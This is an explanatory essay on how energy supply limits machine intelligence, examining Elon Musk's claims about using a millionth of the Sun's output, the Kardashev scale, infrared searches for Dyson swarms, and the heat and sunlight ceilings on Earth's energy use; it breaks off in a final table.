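# Energy and the limits of superintelligence: from Earth's power supply to the output of the Sun

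## The argument and the quantities it uses

Superintelligence is machine intelligence far beyond that of any human. The debate over energy and superintelligence concerns how much machine intelligence a given supply of power could run, and whether the Earth can provide it. Computers use electricity to calculate and release it as heat. AI developers have made much of their progress by using more computers, so more power seems to be a way to get more intelligence. The Sun is by far the largest source of power in the solar system, giving off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, nearly all of it into empty space.

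Elon Musk, chief executive of Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, put the argument in its best-known current form on 16 June 2026. If people harnessed a millionth of the Sun's power for AI, he wrote on X, they would have "much more than a million times the intelligence of all of humanity". Business Today reported that when a commentator asked whether solar satellites around the Earth would be enough, Musk replied that the job would take solar panels and radiators from factories on the Moon, and a mass driver (an electromagnetic launcher that needs no rocket) to throw them into deep space. He gave no timeline. In a February interview, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published as *Elon Musk*, he had made the companion claim that "you can't scale very much on Earth."

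Musk has since made a larger claim. In a 1 December interview with Tablet magazine, translated into Chinese in 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), he said that a small part of the Sun's energy would yield quadrillions of times the combined intelligence of all human brains.

### From power to intelligence

The reasoning behind these remarks runs roughly as follows.

1. A civilisation has some amount of power, P, at its disposal.
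2. It gives a share of that power, f, to computing.
3. Its computers get a certain amount of computing, η, out of each joule of energy.
4. Computing yields ability, and enough computing yields superintelligence.
5. For anyone who stays on Earth, P has a ceiling, and the ceiling is low beside the output of the Sun.

The power, the share and the efficiency multiply:

C = f × P × η

Here C is the rate of computing. Engineers usually count AI computing in floating-point operations, or FLOP; one FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. A watt is one joule per second, so with P in watts and η in FLOP per joule, C is in FLOP per second. If half the output of a one-gigawatt (10⁹ W) power plant goes to the chips (f = 0.5), and the chips do 10¹² FLOP per joule, a round number chosen for illustration, then C is 0.5 × 10⁹ × 10¹², or 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second. Ten times the power or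 ten times the efficiency would give ten times the computing. Anyone who argues from P alone is therefore making an assumption about f and η, even if only that they stay fixed.

The share f can never exceed 1, and in practice it is well below that. Musk told Patel that at his data centre in Memphis, cooling on the hottest days adds 40% to the power requirement, and the need to take generators out of service for maintenance adds another 20–25% on top of that. Together, these leave the computers with somewhat less than three-fifths of the generating capacity that has to be built. The efficiency η, by contrast, can change by many powers of ten, and has done so over the history of computing.

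There is no such formula for getting from computing to ability. C is a number of operations per second, while Musk's phrase "the intelligence of all of humanity" implies that intelligence can be added up person by person. A million times humanity could mean eight quadrillion minds of ordinary human ability, or one mind a million times as able as our whole species, if that has a definite meaning. Eight quadrillion ordinary minds could do an enormous amount of work, but it does not follow that any of them would understand something no human can, which is what "superintelligence" usually implies. Business Today, in a second report on the June post, described the link between AI capabilities and computing and energy as widely accepted in the industry. That is fair, but the industry agrees only that more computing and energy make AI more capable, and it is harder to establish how much more.

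### Watts, fuel and electricity

Power is the rate at which energy is supplied or used. Agencies tend to publish electricity figures in terawatt-hours per year, and dividing by the 8,760 hours in a year gives the average power. Data centres used about 485 TWh in 2025, an average of about 55 GW. That total includes web hosting, storage and business software as well as AI. Patel put the world's "compute" at perhaps 20–25 GW in February 2026, presumably meaning AI hardware.

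Builders quote capacity, the most that a plant can deliver. The gap between capacity and average output may be modest for a gas turbine, but it is large for solar panels on the ground. If panels average a quarter of their rated output, it takes about four terawatts of them to supply one terawatt (10¹² W) of continuous power. All the comparisons below use continuous power.

A second distinction, between primary energy and electricity, matters more for the argument. Primary energy is all the energy that people take from fuels and natural flows before conversion losses, so it includes the heat that a coal power station loses through its cooling towers. The world uses primary energy at a rate of about 2 × 10¹³ W. It generates roughly 31,000 TWh of electricity a year, which is about 3.5 × 10¹² W, or about a sixth of primary energy use. Comparing a future AI's power use with one figure rather than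 the other therefore changes the result about sixfold.

| Quantity | Continuous power (W) | Fraction of the Sun's output | One part in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres, 2025 | 5.5 × 10¹⁰ | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 7,000 trillion |
| World electricity | 3.5 × 10¹² | 9 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 110 trillion |
| World primary energy | 2 × 10¹³ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 19 trillion |
| Sunlight reaching Earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.2 billion |
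| A millionth of the Sun | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 10⁻⁶ | 1 million |
| The whole Sun | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 1 | 1 |

A millionth of the Sun's output is about 2,200 times the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and about 19 million times present primary energy use. Musk is therefore right that nobody could collect that much power on this planet, even with perfect collectors covering every ocean and continent. Nuclear fusion on Earth would not solve the problem either, because reactors producing that much power would release about 2,200 times as much heat as the planet now receives from sunlight.

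It is much less clear that the table supports "you can't scale very much on Earth". Sunlight reaching the Earth exceeds primary energy use by a factor of about 8,500. Even without new power stations, the data centres' 55 GW could grow about sixtyfold before it equalled present electricity output, though that would leave no electricity for other uses. When Patel asked whether "very much" meant terawatts, Musk said yes, and pointed out that the United States uses only half a terawatt of electricity on average. But one terawatt is less than a hundred-thousandth of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. The obstacles Musk then listed at that scale were permits, import tariffs on solar panels, slow utilities and a backlog of gas turbines. These limit how quickly capacity can be built but don't set a physical ceiling on P, so a reader who accepts that there is a ceiling has no reason yet to think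 a terawatt is close to it.

### Musk's own fractions

Musk has stated the proportions many times over the year, and most of his figures agree with the table. He told Patel that the Earth receives about half a billionth of the Sun's energy; the figure is 0.45 billionths. In a conversation of 11 June, transcribed as *Elon Musk explains why Starship is key to harnessing the Sun's power* (2026), he said that humanity uses "much less than a trillionth" of the Sun's output and that reaching a millionth would take "much more than a million" times as much energy as now. Both claims are correct, and the second follows from the first by division. When SpaceX merged with his AI company xAI in February, he wrote that a millionth of the Sun was "over a million times" what civilisation uses, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk says a sentient sun built from a million satellites*, which understates the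 ratio by a factor of 19.

In November, Elon Musk told the investor Ron Baron that even a millionfold rise in energy use would take only a small part of the Sun's output, as Soha's *Tỷ phú Elon Musk khẳng định AI sẽ bùng nổ quy mô* reported in Vietnamese. This is correct, since it would take about one twenty-millionth of that output. That much energy would also be more than a hundred times all the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

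One of the figures is wrong. In the interview with Patel, he put a millionth of the Sun's output at roughly 100,000 times present electricity generation, "give or take an order of magnitude". The ratio is about 110 million, so he was off by a factor of about a thousand, when he had allowed for a factor of ten. The error matters because he then estimated that a mass driver on the Moon could launch perhaps a petawatt (10¹⁵ W) of capacity a year. At that rate, reaching a millionth of the Sun's output would take about 350 years by his ratio, but about 380,000 years by the correct one. The launch rate need not stay constant, but the goal is still far more remote than the small fraction makes it sound.

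A remark Musk made in September 2025 creates more difficulty for the June claim. When an interviewer on the All-In podcast asked how much better a model gets with more computing, he gave a rough rule of thumb that ten times the computing doubles the intelligence (The Singju Post, *Transcript Elon Musk on DOGE Optimus Starlink smartphones on All-In Podcast*). A millionth of the Sun's output is about 7 billion times the power of today's data centres, or slightly less than ten tenfold increases. If f and η stay the same, intelligence would double slightly fewer than ten times, a gain of about 900 times. A millionfold gain would take twenty tenfold increases, and the whole Sun supplies fewer than sixteen. Even if today's data centres already equalled all of humanity, the rule would leave a millionth of the Sun's output a thousandfold short of the claim.

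Musk called the relation between computing and ability logarithmic, but a doubling of ability for every tenfold increase in computing is a power law, in which ability grows as computing to the power 0.3. In a true logarithmic relation, each tenfold increase adds the same fixed amount, so the total gain is smaller. His example, a rise from an IQ of 100 to 200, fits either reading. If the next tenfold increase leads to 300 rather than 400, a millionth of the Sun's output brings the score to about 1,080. That is roughly an elevenfold gain, though ratios of IQ scores don't mean much.

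There are two ways to reconcile the remarks. One is to read the June claim as being about the number of minds, since twice the power can run twice as many copies of a system, whatever its ability. The other is to assume that η rises steeply along with P, in which case part of the gain comes from better chips rather than from the Sun's power.

### Three conclusions from the same premises

Musk holds that enough energy would make vast intelligence possible, and that getting it means going beyond the Earth. His argument does not depend on his dates or multiples. C grows in proportion to P, the Sun emits about 20 trillion times as much power as humanity uses, and no known physical law prevents us from collecting more of it in space. Even if ability increases very slowly with computing, trillions of times more computing could still increase it a lot. The same outlook underlies the Kardashev scale,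 which ranks civilisations by whether they command the power of a planet, a star or a galaxy. It also has a nearer-term commercial application. In January, SpaceX asked the American communications regulator for permission to launch up to a million data-centre satellites (Ma, 2026, *Musk predicts more AI capacity will be in orbit than on earth*).

Others start from the same dependence on energy and conclude that it rules superintelligence out. The neuroscientists Klaus Stiefel and Jay Coggan argue that on present semiconductor technology such a system would need more power than a highly industrialised country has. This position depends mainly on η. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, and if machines need vastly more for the same work, a machine far beyond the brain could need more power than any realistic P. Someone who holds this view could still agree with Musk about the Earth, but they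 would disagree about whether η will stay near its present value and whether a supply from space will ever exist.

A third group denies that energy is the binding constraint, meaning the input whose increase would raise output now, while more of the other inputs would do little. For example, power is the binding constraint in a data centre full of chips that sit idle because it has no grid connection, and more chips would not help. Patel raised several objections of this kind. Energy makes up only 10–15% of the cost of owning and running a data centre, and most of the rest goes on processors. A terawatt of solar power would fit on about 1% of the land of the United States. A terawatt of computing needs a terawatt's worth of chips, wherever the electricity comes from. Some economists similarly argue that growth in general comes largely from better methods, not from more fuel. In AI, better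 algorithms reach the same ability with less computing, so a given P can support more ability.

Musk answered the objection about cost by saying that "the availability of energy is the issue". That reply is logically sound, since even a cheap input can be the limit if nobody can get more of it in time. He had said at Davos in January, as Fortune reported, that "the limiting factor for AI deployment is fundamentally electrical power" and that chip makers would soon produce more chips than anyone could switch on. Yet when Patel asked where a terawatt of chips would come from by 2030, Musk answered that "some very big chip fabs" would be necessary, so by his own account the constraint changes. One can consistently think that chips, money or know-how will be the limit in 2030 and that energy will be the limit in some later century, and much of the disagreement comes from people having different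 dates in mind.

No single body of evidence could decide between these positions, because they disagree about different steps of the argument. Calculations of the planet's heat balance bear on the ceiling on Earth, while engineering studies of panels, radiators and launches bear on how large P could become elsewhere and how soon. The evidence on η comes from thermodynamics, which sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information, and from measurements of brains and chips, which show how far present devices are from that minimum. Researchers test the step from computing to ability with scaling experiments, in which they train models with increasing amounts of computing and record how performance changes. To judge whether energy is the limiting factor today, one can look at which data-centre projects have stalled and what they lacked. Statistics on energy use and economic output, by country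 and decade, bear on whether energy limits growth over the long run.

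## The Kardashev scale and searches for civilisations that use whole stars

Nikolai Kardashev, a Soviet radio astronomer, proposed his scale in 1964 to help judge whether anyone on Earth could detect radio signals from other civilisations. Astronomers had recently found a class of strong radio sources they could not explain, which later turned out to be quasars. Jason Wright, an astronomer at Penn State University, said that Kardashev was thinking about these sources at the time (Jacopo Prisco, *Elon Musk’s plans refer to an idea conceived in the 1960s*, CNN, 2026). A more powerful transmitter can be detected from farther away, so Kardashev needed some idea of how much power a civilisation could have.

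Kardashev considered three types of civilisation. Type I has a "technological level close to the level presently attained on the earth" (quoted by the electrical engineer Volkan Gurses in *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales*, 2026). Kardashev put its consumption at 4 × 10¹² W, his estimate for humanity in 1964. Type II harnesses the output of its star, which is 4 × 10²⁶ W for the Sun, and Type III harnesses the output of a galaxy of a hundred billion Suns, or 4 × 10³⁷ W. He used figures like these to calculate how many bits per second a civilisation could send if it broadcast equally in all directions.

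More recently, Robert Gray, who spent years looking for such signals, estimated that a civilisation 1,000 light years away broadcasting in all directions would need about 10¹⁵ W for our searches to detect it with the 100-metre Green Bank telescope. If it aimed a 500-metre dish at us instead, it would need about 10⁸ W, which is one ten-millionth as much power and a tenth of the output of a big power station.

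Many people now take Type I to mean using all the energy available on a planet, or all the sunlight that reaches it. The earliest example Gray found of this later reading dates from 1994. By Kardashev's own definition, humanity was already a Type I civilisation when he wrote, and it now uses about five times as much power.

### Sagan's formula

The American astronomer Carl Sagan thought three types too coarse. In the 1970s he proposed a continuous scale on which each type is ten powers of ten above the last. In the usual form,

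K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10

with P in watts. Type I then means 10¹⁶ W, Type II 10²⁶ W and Type III 10³⁶ W. Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ W, and the logarithm of that number is 13.3. Subtracting 6 and dividing by 10 gives K = 0.73.

| Power supply | Watts | K | Multiple of humanity's present use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres, 2025 (as primary energy) | 1.3 × 10¹¹ | 0.51 | 0.007 |
| Kardashev's own Type I | 4 × 10¹² | 0.66 | 0.2 |
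| Humanity today | 2 × 10¹³ | 0.73 | 1 |
| Sagan's Type I | 10¹⁶ | 1.00 | 500 |
| All sunlight reaching Earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 1.12 | 8,500 |
| A millionth of the Sun | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 1.46 | 19 million |
| Sagan's Type II | 10²⁶ | 2.00 | 5 trillion |
| The whole Sun | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 2.06 | 19 trillion |

Humanity scores 0.73 but uses only about 0.2% of Type I power, because the scale is logarithmic. The missing 0.27 represents 2.7 powers of ten, a factor of 500, and Type II is another ten powers of ten beyond Type I. Even enthusiasts misread the score. Centauri Dreams' *Toward Kardashev Type I* (2022) put humanity at "0.728 percent of Type I status", and a reader who took the figure to be 73% asked in the comments why the rest should take 350 to 400 years.

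The scale makes historical growth look small in the same way. Gray puts humanity at 0.61 in 1900 and 0.72 in 2015, a rise of 0.11 that represents a roughly thirteenfold increase in power. Musk's millionth of the Sun's output scores 1.46, which looks like almost half the distance from Type I to Type II.

Forecasts of when humanity might reach Type I differ widely. Jonathan Jiang of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and his colleagues projected 2371, according to Centauri Dreams. Antong Zhang, who led a 2023 study of the question, told Prisco that on current trends it would probably take millennia. Gray estimates about 600 years to Type I and 3,000 to Type II, assuming that power use grows by 1% a year throughout, which can be at least partly tested against economic statistics.

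### What a measure of power leaves out

Kardashev's scale covers only P in the formula C = f × P × η, so a civilisation that wastes its power ranks as high as one that uses the same amount for computing. Ćirković and Bradbury, whom Gurses cites, worked out how many bits a civilisation could process with a given amount of energy at a given temperature. They concluded that "we should either entirely abandon or significantly modify" the classification.

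In his interview with Prisco, Wright defended Sagan's version of the scale by saying that it makes no claim about progress. It can describe how much energy a species uses without assuming that aliens will repeat human history. Zaza Osmanov, a physicist at the Free University of Tbilisi, went further and called the scale "almost the only scientific framework we have" for assessing a civilisation's technological level. The scale ignores what the power is for, which may even help astronomers, because nearly all used energy ends up as heat and telescopes can measure heat.

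In his 2020 paper, *The Extended Kardashev Scale*, Gray tried to clarify the definitions by assigning each type a fixed power, whatever the planet or star. He put Type 0 at one megawatt, roughly the muscle power of several thousand people, and added a Type 4 at 10⁴⁶ W for all the stars in the observable universe. Type I is then only about 6% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, so the label "planetary" is loose. He also proposed separate scales for other quantities, including information. On the information scale, one megabit is zero and humanity's store of at least 10¹⁸ bits is 1.2 or more, far above its score for energy.

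The cosmologist John Barrow ranked civilisations by the smallest things they can manipulate, rather than by the energy they use. His levels run from objects of a civilisation's own size, through genes, molecules, atoms, nuclei and elementary particles, to the structure of space and time. He argued that manipulating large things takes huge amounts of energy, whereas working on small things had proved more economical. Estimates of humanity's level differ, partly because it is hard to say what counts as control. Barrow thought humanity had "only just entered" the level of atoms, while Ćirković put it at about the level of genes. Gurses, who counts laboratory control of single electron spins, puts it at the level of elementary particles.

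Gurses combined Kardashev's scale with Barrow's in September 2026 by counting what he calls control operations. One such operation sets a single two-valued property of matter, such as a bit in a memory, to a chosen value. Dividing the available power by the energy per operation, ε, gives the greatest number of operations per second. Taking logarithms turns that division into a sum, Ξ = K + B, where K comes from Sagan's formula and B measures efficiency:

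B = (1/10) × log₁₀(ε₀ / ε)

Here ε₀ is 2.6 × 10⁻²³ J, the least energy needed to erase one bit at the temperature of the night sky, 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. A civilisation that works at this limit has B = 0, and a less efficient one has a negative B. Present logic gates use about 60 million times ε₀ per operation, counting the energy in the fuel, which gives B = −0.78. Adding K = 0.73 gives Ξ = −0.05, or about 10²⁸ operations per second if humanity used all its power to run these gates.

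Gurses estimates that the energy per logic operation has fallen by 11.7 powers of ten since 1950. Humanity's total power use rose by little more than one power of ten between 1900 and 2015. Efficiency therefore accounts for nearly all of the growth in humanity's capacity to compute, but K does not measure efficiency. Efficiency cannot improve for ever, because B cannot rise above zero for operations that erase bits and radiate the heat into the present sky. A civilisation at that limit could perform more of these operations only by using more power, so Musk's argument is stronger for the very distant future than for the present. A count of operations also does not measure what they achieve, since a machine that only filled its memory with zeros would score as well as one that proved theorems.

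### Type II as a goal

In SpaceX's application for its data-centre satellites, Musk called the constellation "a first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization". Wright told Prisco that this is technically true, but that harnessing the whole Sun "is not a realistic or desirable goal for humanity to be pursuing". It would take more material than the asteroid belt contains, he said, and could alter the structure of the solar system and the habitability of the Earth.

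Philip Metzger, a planetary physicist at the University of Central Florida, is closer to Musk's position. He told Prisco that using all of a planet's energy would destroy the planet, so people should move industry into space and in effect skip Type I. He disagrees with Wright less than it seems, because Wright objects to taking all of the Sun's output. Metzger wants factories on the Moon that help to build more factories, and these would need only a minute fraction of that output for a very long time.

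Scientific American's *What is the Kardashev scale, and can we climb it?* makes a more general critique. It points out that electricity from solar panels around a star has limited use on the spot, so it must be stored or sent elsewhere. This is a serious difficulty for starships and cities but a much smaller one for AI, because computers can sit next to the panels and transmit only their results. The article also suggests that fusion could probably meet any need we can currently conceive of, so we wouldn't have to enclose the Sun. That may be true, but Musk has in mind a demand for computing far beyond present needs.

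The last objection in the Scientific American article is about values. The scale leaves out art, society and our understanding of ourselves, and the article compares expansion for its own sake to plagues of locusts and metastasising cancer. A reader could accept every step of the argument from energy to intelligence and still agree with this objection.

### Searching for waste heat

Astronomers can look for civilisations that have already reached Type II. The physicist Freeman Dyson suggested such a search in 1960, proposing that an advanced civilisation might surround its star with a structure that absorbs the light. He first called this structure a "spherical shell". *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) recounts that he then clarified, in a reply to critics, that he meant a swarm of separate collectors in orbit, since a solid sphere would be very unstable.

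The search relies on conservation of energy. If collectors absorb a fraction of a star's light, the star looks dimmer by that fraction. Unless the builders store the energy or beam it away, the collectors must radiate the same power as heat. Sunlight is brightest at a wavelength of about half a micrometre, while an object near room temperature glows mostly around 10 micrometres, in the mid-infrared. A partial swarm would therefore show up as a star with too much infrared light for its type, whether or not its builders intended to be detected.

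Warm dust also makes a star brighter in the infrared. Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024), in *Project Hephaistos*, point out that their model of a star with a swarm is identical to a standard model of a star with a thin disc of debris. Infrared brightness alone can therefore identify candidates but cannot prove that any is artificial.

Wright's group at Penn State applied the idea to whole galaxies in a project called G-HAT. They started from Michael Hart's 1975 argument that a spacefaring species would colonise its galaxy in a short time compared with the galaxy's age. If Hart was right, most galaxies should be empty or full, and a full one might have collectors around most of its stars. Griffith, Wright and colleagues (2015), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, looked for such galaxies in data from WISE, a space telescope that surveyed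 the whole sky in the infrared. They began with about 200,000 sources that looked larger than a point at 12 micrometres. After discarding artefacts and obvious stars and nebulae, they inspected some 76,000 by eye and catalogued the 563 reddest.

Griffith and colleagues estimated that the search had effectively covered about 100,000 galaxies, counting those big enough to have entered the sample if they had been bright in the infrared. The only earlier search in the peer-reviewed literature had covered 163 galaxies. No galaxy turned more than 85% of its starlight into mid-infrared light. Fifty emitted enough infrared light to be consistent with a figure above 50%. Griffith and colleagues presumed that these were natural galaxies forming many new stars, though they had not rigorously checked each one.

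The calculation treated all the excess infrared as waste heat, including whatever came from dust, so the true figures for any civilisation must be lower. But the search would have missed a civilisation that used a tenth of the light of a dusty spiral galaxy, or one whose heat came out mainly at wavelengths that WISE did not observe.

### The Hephaistos candidates

Project Hephaistos, led from Uppsala University, searches our own galaxy. In 2022 its astronomers analysed more than 100 million stars and set upper limits on the share that could have partial Dyson spheres. In the most favourable case, the limit was about 1 in 100,000. Suazo and colleagues then searched about 5 million stars within 300 parsecs (roughly 1,000 light years) for individual candidates.

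The researchers kept the roughly 320,000 stars that WISE had detected at both 12 and 22 micrometres. They calculated how 265 ordinary stars would look with swarms of various sizes and temperatures, each covering at least a tenth of the star. This gave 220,745 models, and about 11,000 of the observed stars closely matched one of them. A neural network removed stars that lay in nebulae. Further checks for natural explanations, weak signals and blended images left seven candidates, labelled A to G, all of them red dwarfs.

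The excess infrared light was between 7% and 17% of each candidate's total output. For a red dwarf with 3% of the Sun's luminosity, a tenth of the light is about 10²⁴ W, so a civilisation whose swarm captured that much would be at K = 1.8.

Radio astronomers soon raised doubts. *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates* (2024) reported radio sources close to A, B and G on the sky. Red dwarfs rarely emit steady radio waves that we can detect, but distant galaxies with active black holes often do. Later, sharper radio images showed that the source near G was such a galaxy, more than five arcseconds from the star (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). WISE positions showed that the longer-wavelength infrared attributed to G also came from the galaxy.

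Korn, Suazo and colleagues (July 2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, found that the candidates are otherwise ordinary red dwarfs, and that those with spectra show no sign of being young enough for a thick dust disc to be likely. Ren, Garrett and colleagues (July 2026), in *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, compared the precise positions of the stars with the positions of the infrared light. Their results point strongly to galaxies behind candidates B and C and suggest one behind A. They found only marginal evidence of contamination for E and F, and no obvious contamination for D.

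Using the James Webb Space Telescope, Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, found that the infrared attributed to stars D and E comes from background galaxies. Each galaxy appears about one arcsecond from its star on the sky but is billions of light years away. A swarm warm enough to explain the infrared would lie so close to its star that even Webb would see the two as a single point. At 15 micrometres, star D contributes only about 2% of the light, and neither star shows any sign of an infrared excess of its own.

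Background galaxies account for three of the original seven candidates and probably for two more. A is doubtful, and F remains open. Korn and colleagues added three weaker candidates, H, I and J. The archives show no obvious contamination of I, but the same was true of D before Webb observed it.

Zackrisson and colleagues also explain why the team had expected so few coincidences. The estimated chance of a suitable galaxy lying within 3.25 arcseconds of a given star was about 1 in 80,000. In 2024 the team applied this chance only to the stars that WISE had detected at the longer wavelengths, which gave two or three cases. But some of those stars may have been detected at those wavelengths only because a galaxy behind them supplied the infrared light. Among all 5 million stars, the same chance gives about 60 cases. This is an overestimate, because other checks would have removed many of them,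 but seven could easily remain.

### What finding nothing implies

These searches limit how common captured stars can be. G-HAT found no galaxies above its 85% threshold among 100,000. If it would have detected every such galaxy, then fewer than about 3 galaxies in 100,000 are above that threshold, with 95% confidence. Wright told Prisco that Dyson spheres in our own galaxy must be "extremely rare" if they exist at all.

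We can infer much less from this about where intelligence leads, because the surveys limit only the expected number of swarms, which is the number of technological civilisations multiplied by the share of them that build one. If there are no other civilisations nearby, our telescopes would have found nothing even if every civilisation eventually encloses its star. If civilisations are common, few of them can have built swarms, but we cannot tell from the infrared data whether the rest found it too difficult, had no use for the power or died out first.

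Wright's group drew a bolder conclusion in an earlier paper in the series, *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014). They argued that since no civilisation seems to outshine its own galaxy, no level of technology gives easy access to "free" energy. This follows only if some civilisations are advanced enough to have tried.

The surveys would also miss almost everything between humanity's present power use and Type II. Suazo and colleagues modelled swarms that cover at least a tenth of a star. A swarm that collected a millionth of a star's light, as Musk proposes for the Sun, would be 100,000 times below that minimum, and they would not have detected it around any star in their sample.

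## How much energy could be used on Earth

Whether AI can "scale very much on Earth" depends on how much power a civilisation could use without leaving the planet. The Earth intercepts a fixed amount of sunlight, which limits solar power and almost every other source that derives from sunlight, including wind and hydroelectricity. Nuclear power is not subject to that limit, but the heat it releases warms the planet, which limits how much of it can be used. A few measured quantities are enough to estimate both limits.

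### The sunlight ceiling

The Earth intercepts as much sunlight as a flat disc of the same width would. With the Earth's radius R at 6,370 km, the disc's area is πR², or 1.27 × 10¹⁴ square metres. Each square metre facing the Sun at our distance receives about 1,360 W, so the total is 1.7 × 10¹⁷ W.

Nobody could turn all the sunlight that reaches Earth into electricity. In 2011, Tom Murphy, a physicist at the University of California, San Diego, made a rough estimate of the usable part on his blog, Do the Math. He left out the 30% that clouds, air and ground reflect, counted only solar panels on land, and assumed that they convert a fifth of the light.

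| Step | Power remaining (W) |
|---|---|
| Sunlight reaching the Earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ |
| Less the 30% reflected | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ |
| Land only (28% of the globe) | 3.4 × 10¹⁶ |
| Panels 20% efficient | 7 × 10¹⁵ |

The last figure is about 2,000 times the world's present electricity output and over 100,000 times what data centres use. It is already an average over day and night, but supplying power at night would require storing it or sending it from the sunlit side of the planet.

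Air absorbs some of the light that Murphy counted, so panels on the ground would collect somewhat less. Better panels would collect more. *Macroeconomic dynamics in a finite world based on thermodynamic potential* puts the limit for any conceivable solar device at about 70% efficiency, which would multiply the ceiling by 3.5. The assumption about land is the most debatable, and it cannot be resolved with physics. Murphy asked where people would grow food if panels covered every square metre. Panels on one per cent of the world's land would still supply about 7 × 10¹³ W, twenty times present electricity output.

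Plants need land but use little of the sunlight that falls on it. According to Asimov Press's *The Sunlight Budget of Earth*, solar panels, crops, forests, grazing land, wild plants and ocean plankton together use about 0.5% of the sunlight that the Earth's surface absorbs.

### The heat ceiling

Fusion reactors could run on deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen found in seawater. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) estimates that the oceans hold enough deuterium to release 1.6 × 10³¹ J. At sixty times humanity's present rate of energy use, the deuterium would last about 400 million years. The heat from using that much energy would become a problem long before the fuel ran out.

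Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, and the Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. By the Stefan–Boltzmann law, the power a surface radiates is proportional to the fourth power of its absolute temperature T. In balance,

absorbed sunlight + heat from fuels and reactors = 4πR² × σT⁴

where 4πR² is the area of the whole globe, 5.1 × 10¹⁴ square metres, and σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ W per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. With 1.2 × 10¹⁷ W of absorbed sunlight and nothing else, T is 255 K, or −18 °C. That is the Earth's temperature as seen from space, where much of the radiation comes from high in the atmosphere. Greenhouse gases keep the surface about 33 K warmer, at 288 K. Because of the fourth power, 1% more heat raises the temperature by only a quarter of 1%.

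If reactors released heat equal to 1% of the absorbed sunlight, they would release 1.2 × 10¹⁵ W. That is sixty times present primary energy use, or 2.4 W per square metre of the Earth's surface. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, put today's waste heat at 0.04 W per square metre and today's forcing (the change in the planet's heat balance) from human greenhouse gases at 2.7. Carbon dioxide alone accounts for a little over 2. A sixtyfold rise in power from fuels or reactors would therefore disturb the climate about as much as all the carbon dioxide people have added to the air. But the heating would stop when the reactors did, whereas carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries.

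The balance equation gives about 0.7 K of warming for this case. The true figure would be higher, because warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat. Balbi and Lingam checked their version of the equation against a climate simulation of waste heat in 2100. For the continental United States and western Europe, their equation gave 0.36 K and the simulation gave 0.44 to 0.54 K.

The terawatt that Musk and Patel discussed is far below this level, so waste heat is not an obstacle to AI on that scale. Generating a terawatt of electricity in nuclear plants at 40% efficiency, and then using it, would release 2.5 terawatts of heat, or 0.005 W per square metre of Earth's surface.

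The limit on energy use depends on how much warming people would accept. Balbi and Lingam use two thresholds. The first is a rapid rise of about 6 K, which ecological models suggest could cause a global collapse of biodiversity. The second is a rise of about 42 K, which would cause a "moist greenhouse", in which the atmosphere becomes so humid that the planet loses its water. *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth* (Abbot and Malani, 2025) adds a limit from more detailed climate models, in which 10% to 21% more sunlight sets off a runaway greenhouse.

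| Level of added heat | W per square metre | Total (W) | Multiple of present primary energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.04 | 2 × 10¹³ | 1 |
| 1% of absorbed sunlight | 2.4 | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 60 |
| 6 K warming | 20 | 10¹⁶ | 500 |
| Runaway greenhouse in climate models | 24–50 | 1.2–2.6 × 10¹⁶ | 600–1,300 |
| 42 K warming | 170 | 9 × 10¹⁶ | 4,400 |
| Surface at 100 °C | 520 | 2.6 × 10¹⁷ | 13,000 |

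The rows for 6 K, 42 K and 100 °C come from simple balance equations and probably overstate how much energy could be used. At 24 W per square metre, the equation gives only about 7 K of warming, but in at least one climate model that much heat is enough to cause a runaway greenhouse. The 6 K threshold is at about 10¹⁶ W, which is Sagan's Type I, so a civilisation that reached Type I on Earth using fusion would severely damage the planet.

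People could offset the heat from additional energy use by blocking sunlight, for instance with reflective particles or shades in space. Blocking 1% of the sunlight would offset the 1.2 × 10¹⁵ W in the example. Even blocking all of it would offset only 1.2 × 10¹⁷ W, and would leave the planet in permanent darkness.

### Why solar panels add some heat

Sunlight warms the ground it falls on. If a solar panel intercepts the light, part of the energy heats the panel and the rest becomes electricity, which turns into heat wherever someone uses it. The total heat stays the same unless the panel reflects less light than the ground did, which is usually the case because panels are dark.

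Balbi and Lingam give the extra heat, averaged over the planet, as

Q = (S/4) × f × (A − Aₛ)

where S is the solar flux of 1,360 W per square metre, f is the share of the Earth's surface under panels, A is the fraction of light reflected before the panels went up and Aₛ is the fraction the panels reflect. Dividing S by four spreads the sunlight over the whole globe. If the panels are perfectly black and replace a surface that reflected 30%, they add 0.3 W of heat for each watt of light they collect.

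By that figure, solar power would heat the Earth much less than nuclear power, but it assumes that panels convert all the light they collect. A black panel that converts only a fifth, on ground that reflects 30% of sunlight, adds 1.5 W of heat per watt of electricity. A nuclear plant at 40% efficiency adds 2.5 W, so solar's advantage there is modest. On ground that reflects only 10%, the same panel adds 0.5 W.

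Every watt beamed to Earth from collectors in orbit adds heat, because the light they collect would otherwise have missed the planet. Conversion losses in orbit stay in space, which is an advantage over a reactor on the ground. Computers in orbit that sent down only data would add almost no heat.

| Source | Heat added to the Earth per watt of electricity | Electricity available if the added heat is 1.2 × 10¹⁵ W |
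|---|---|---|
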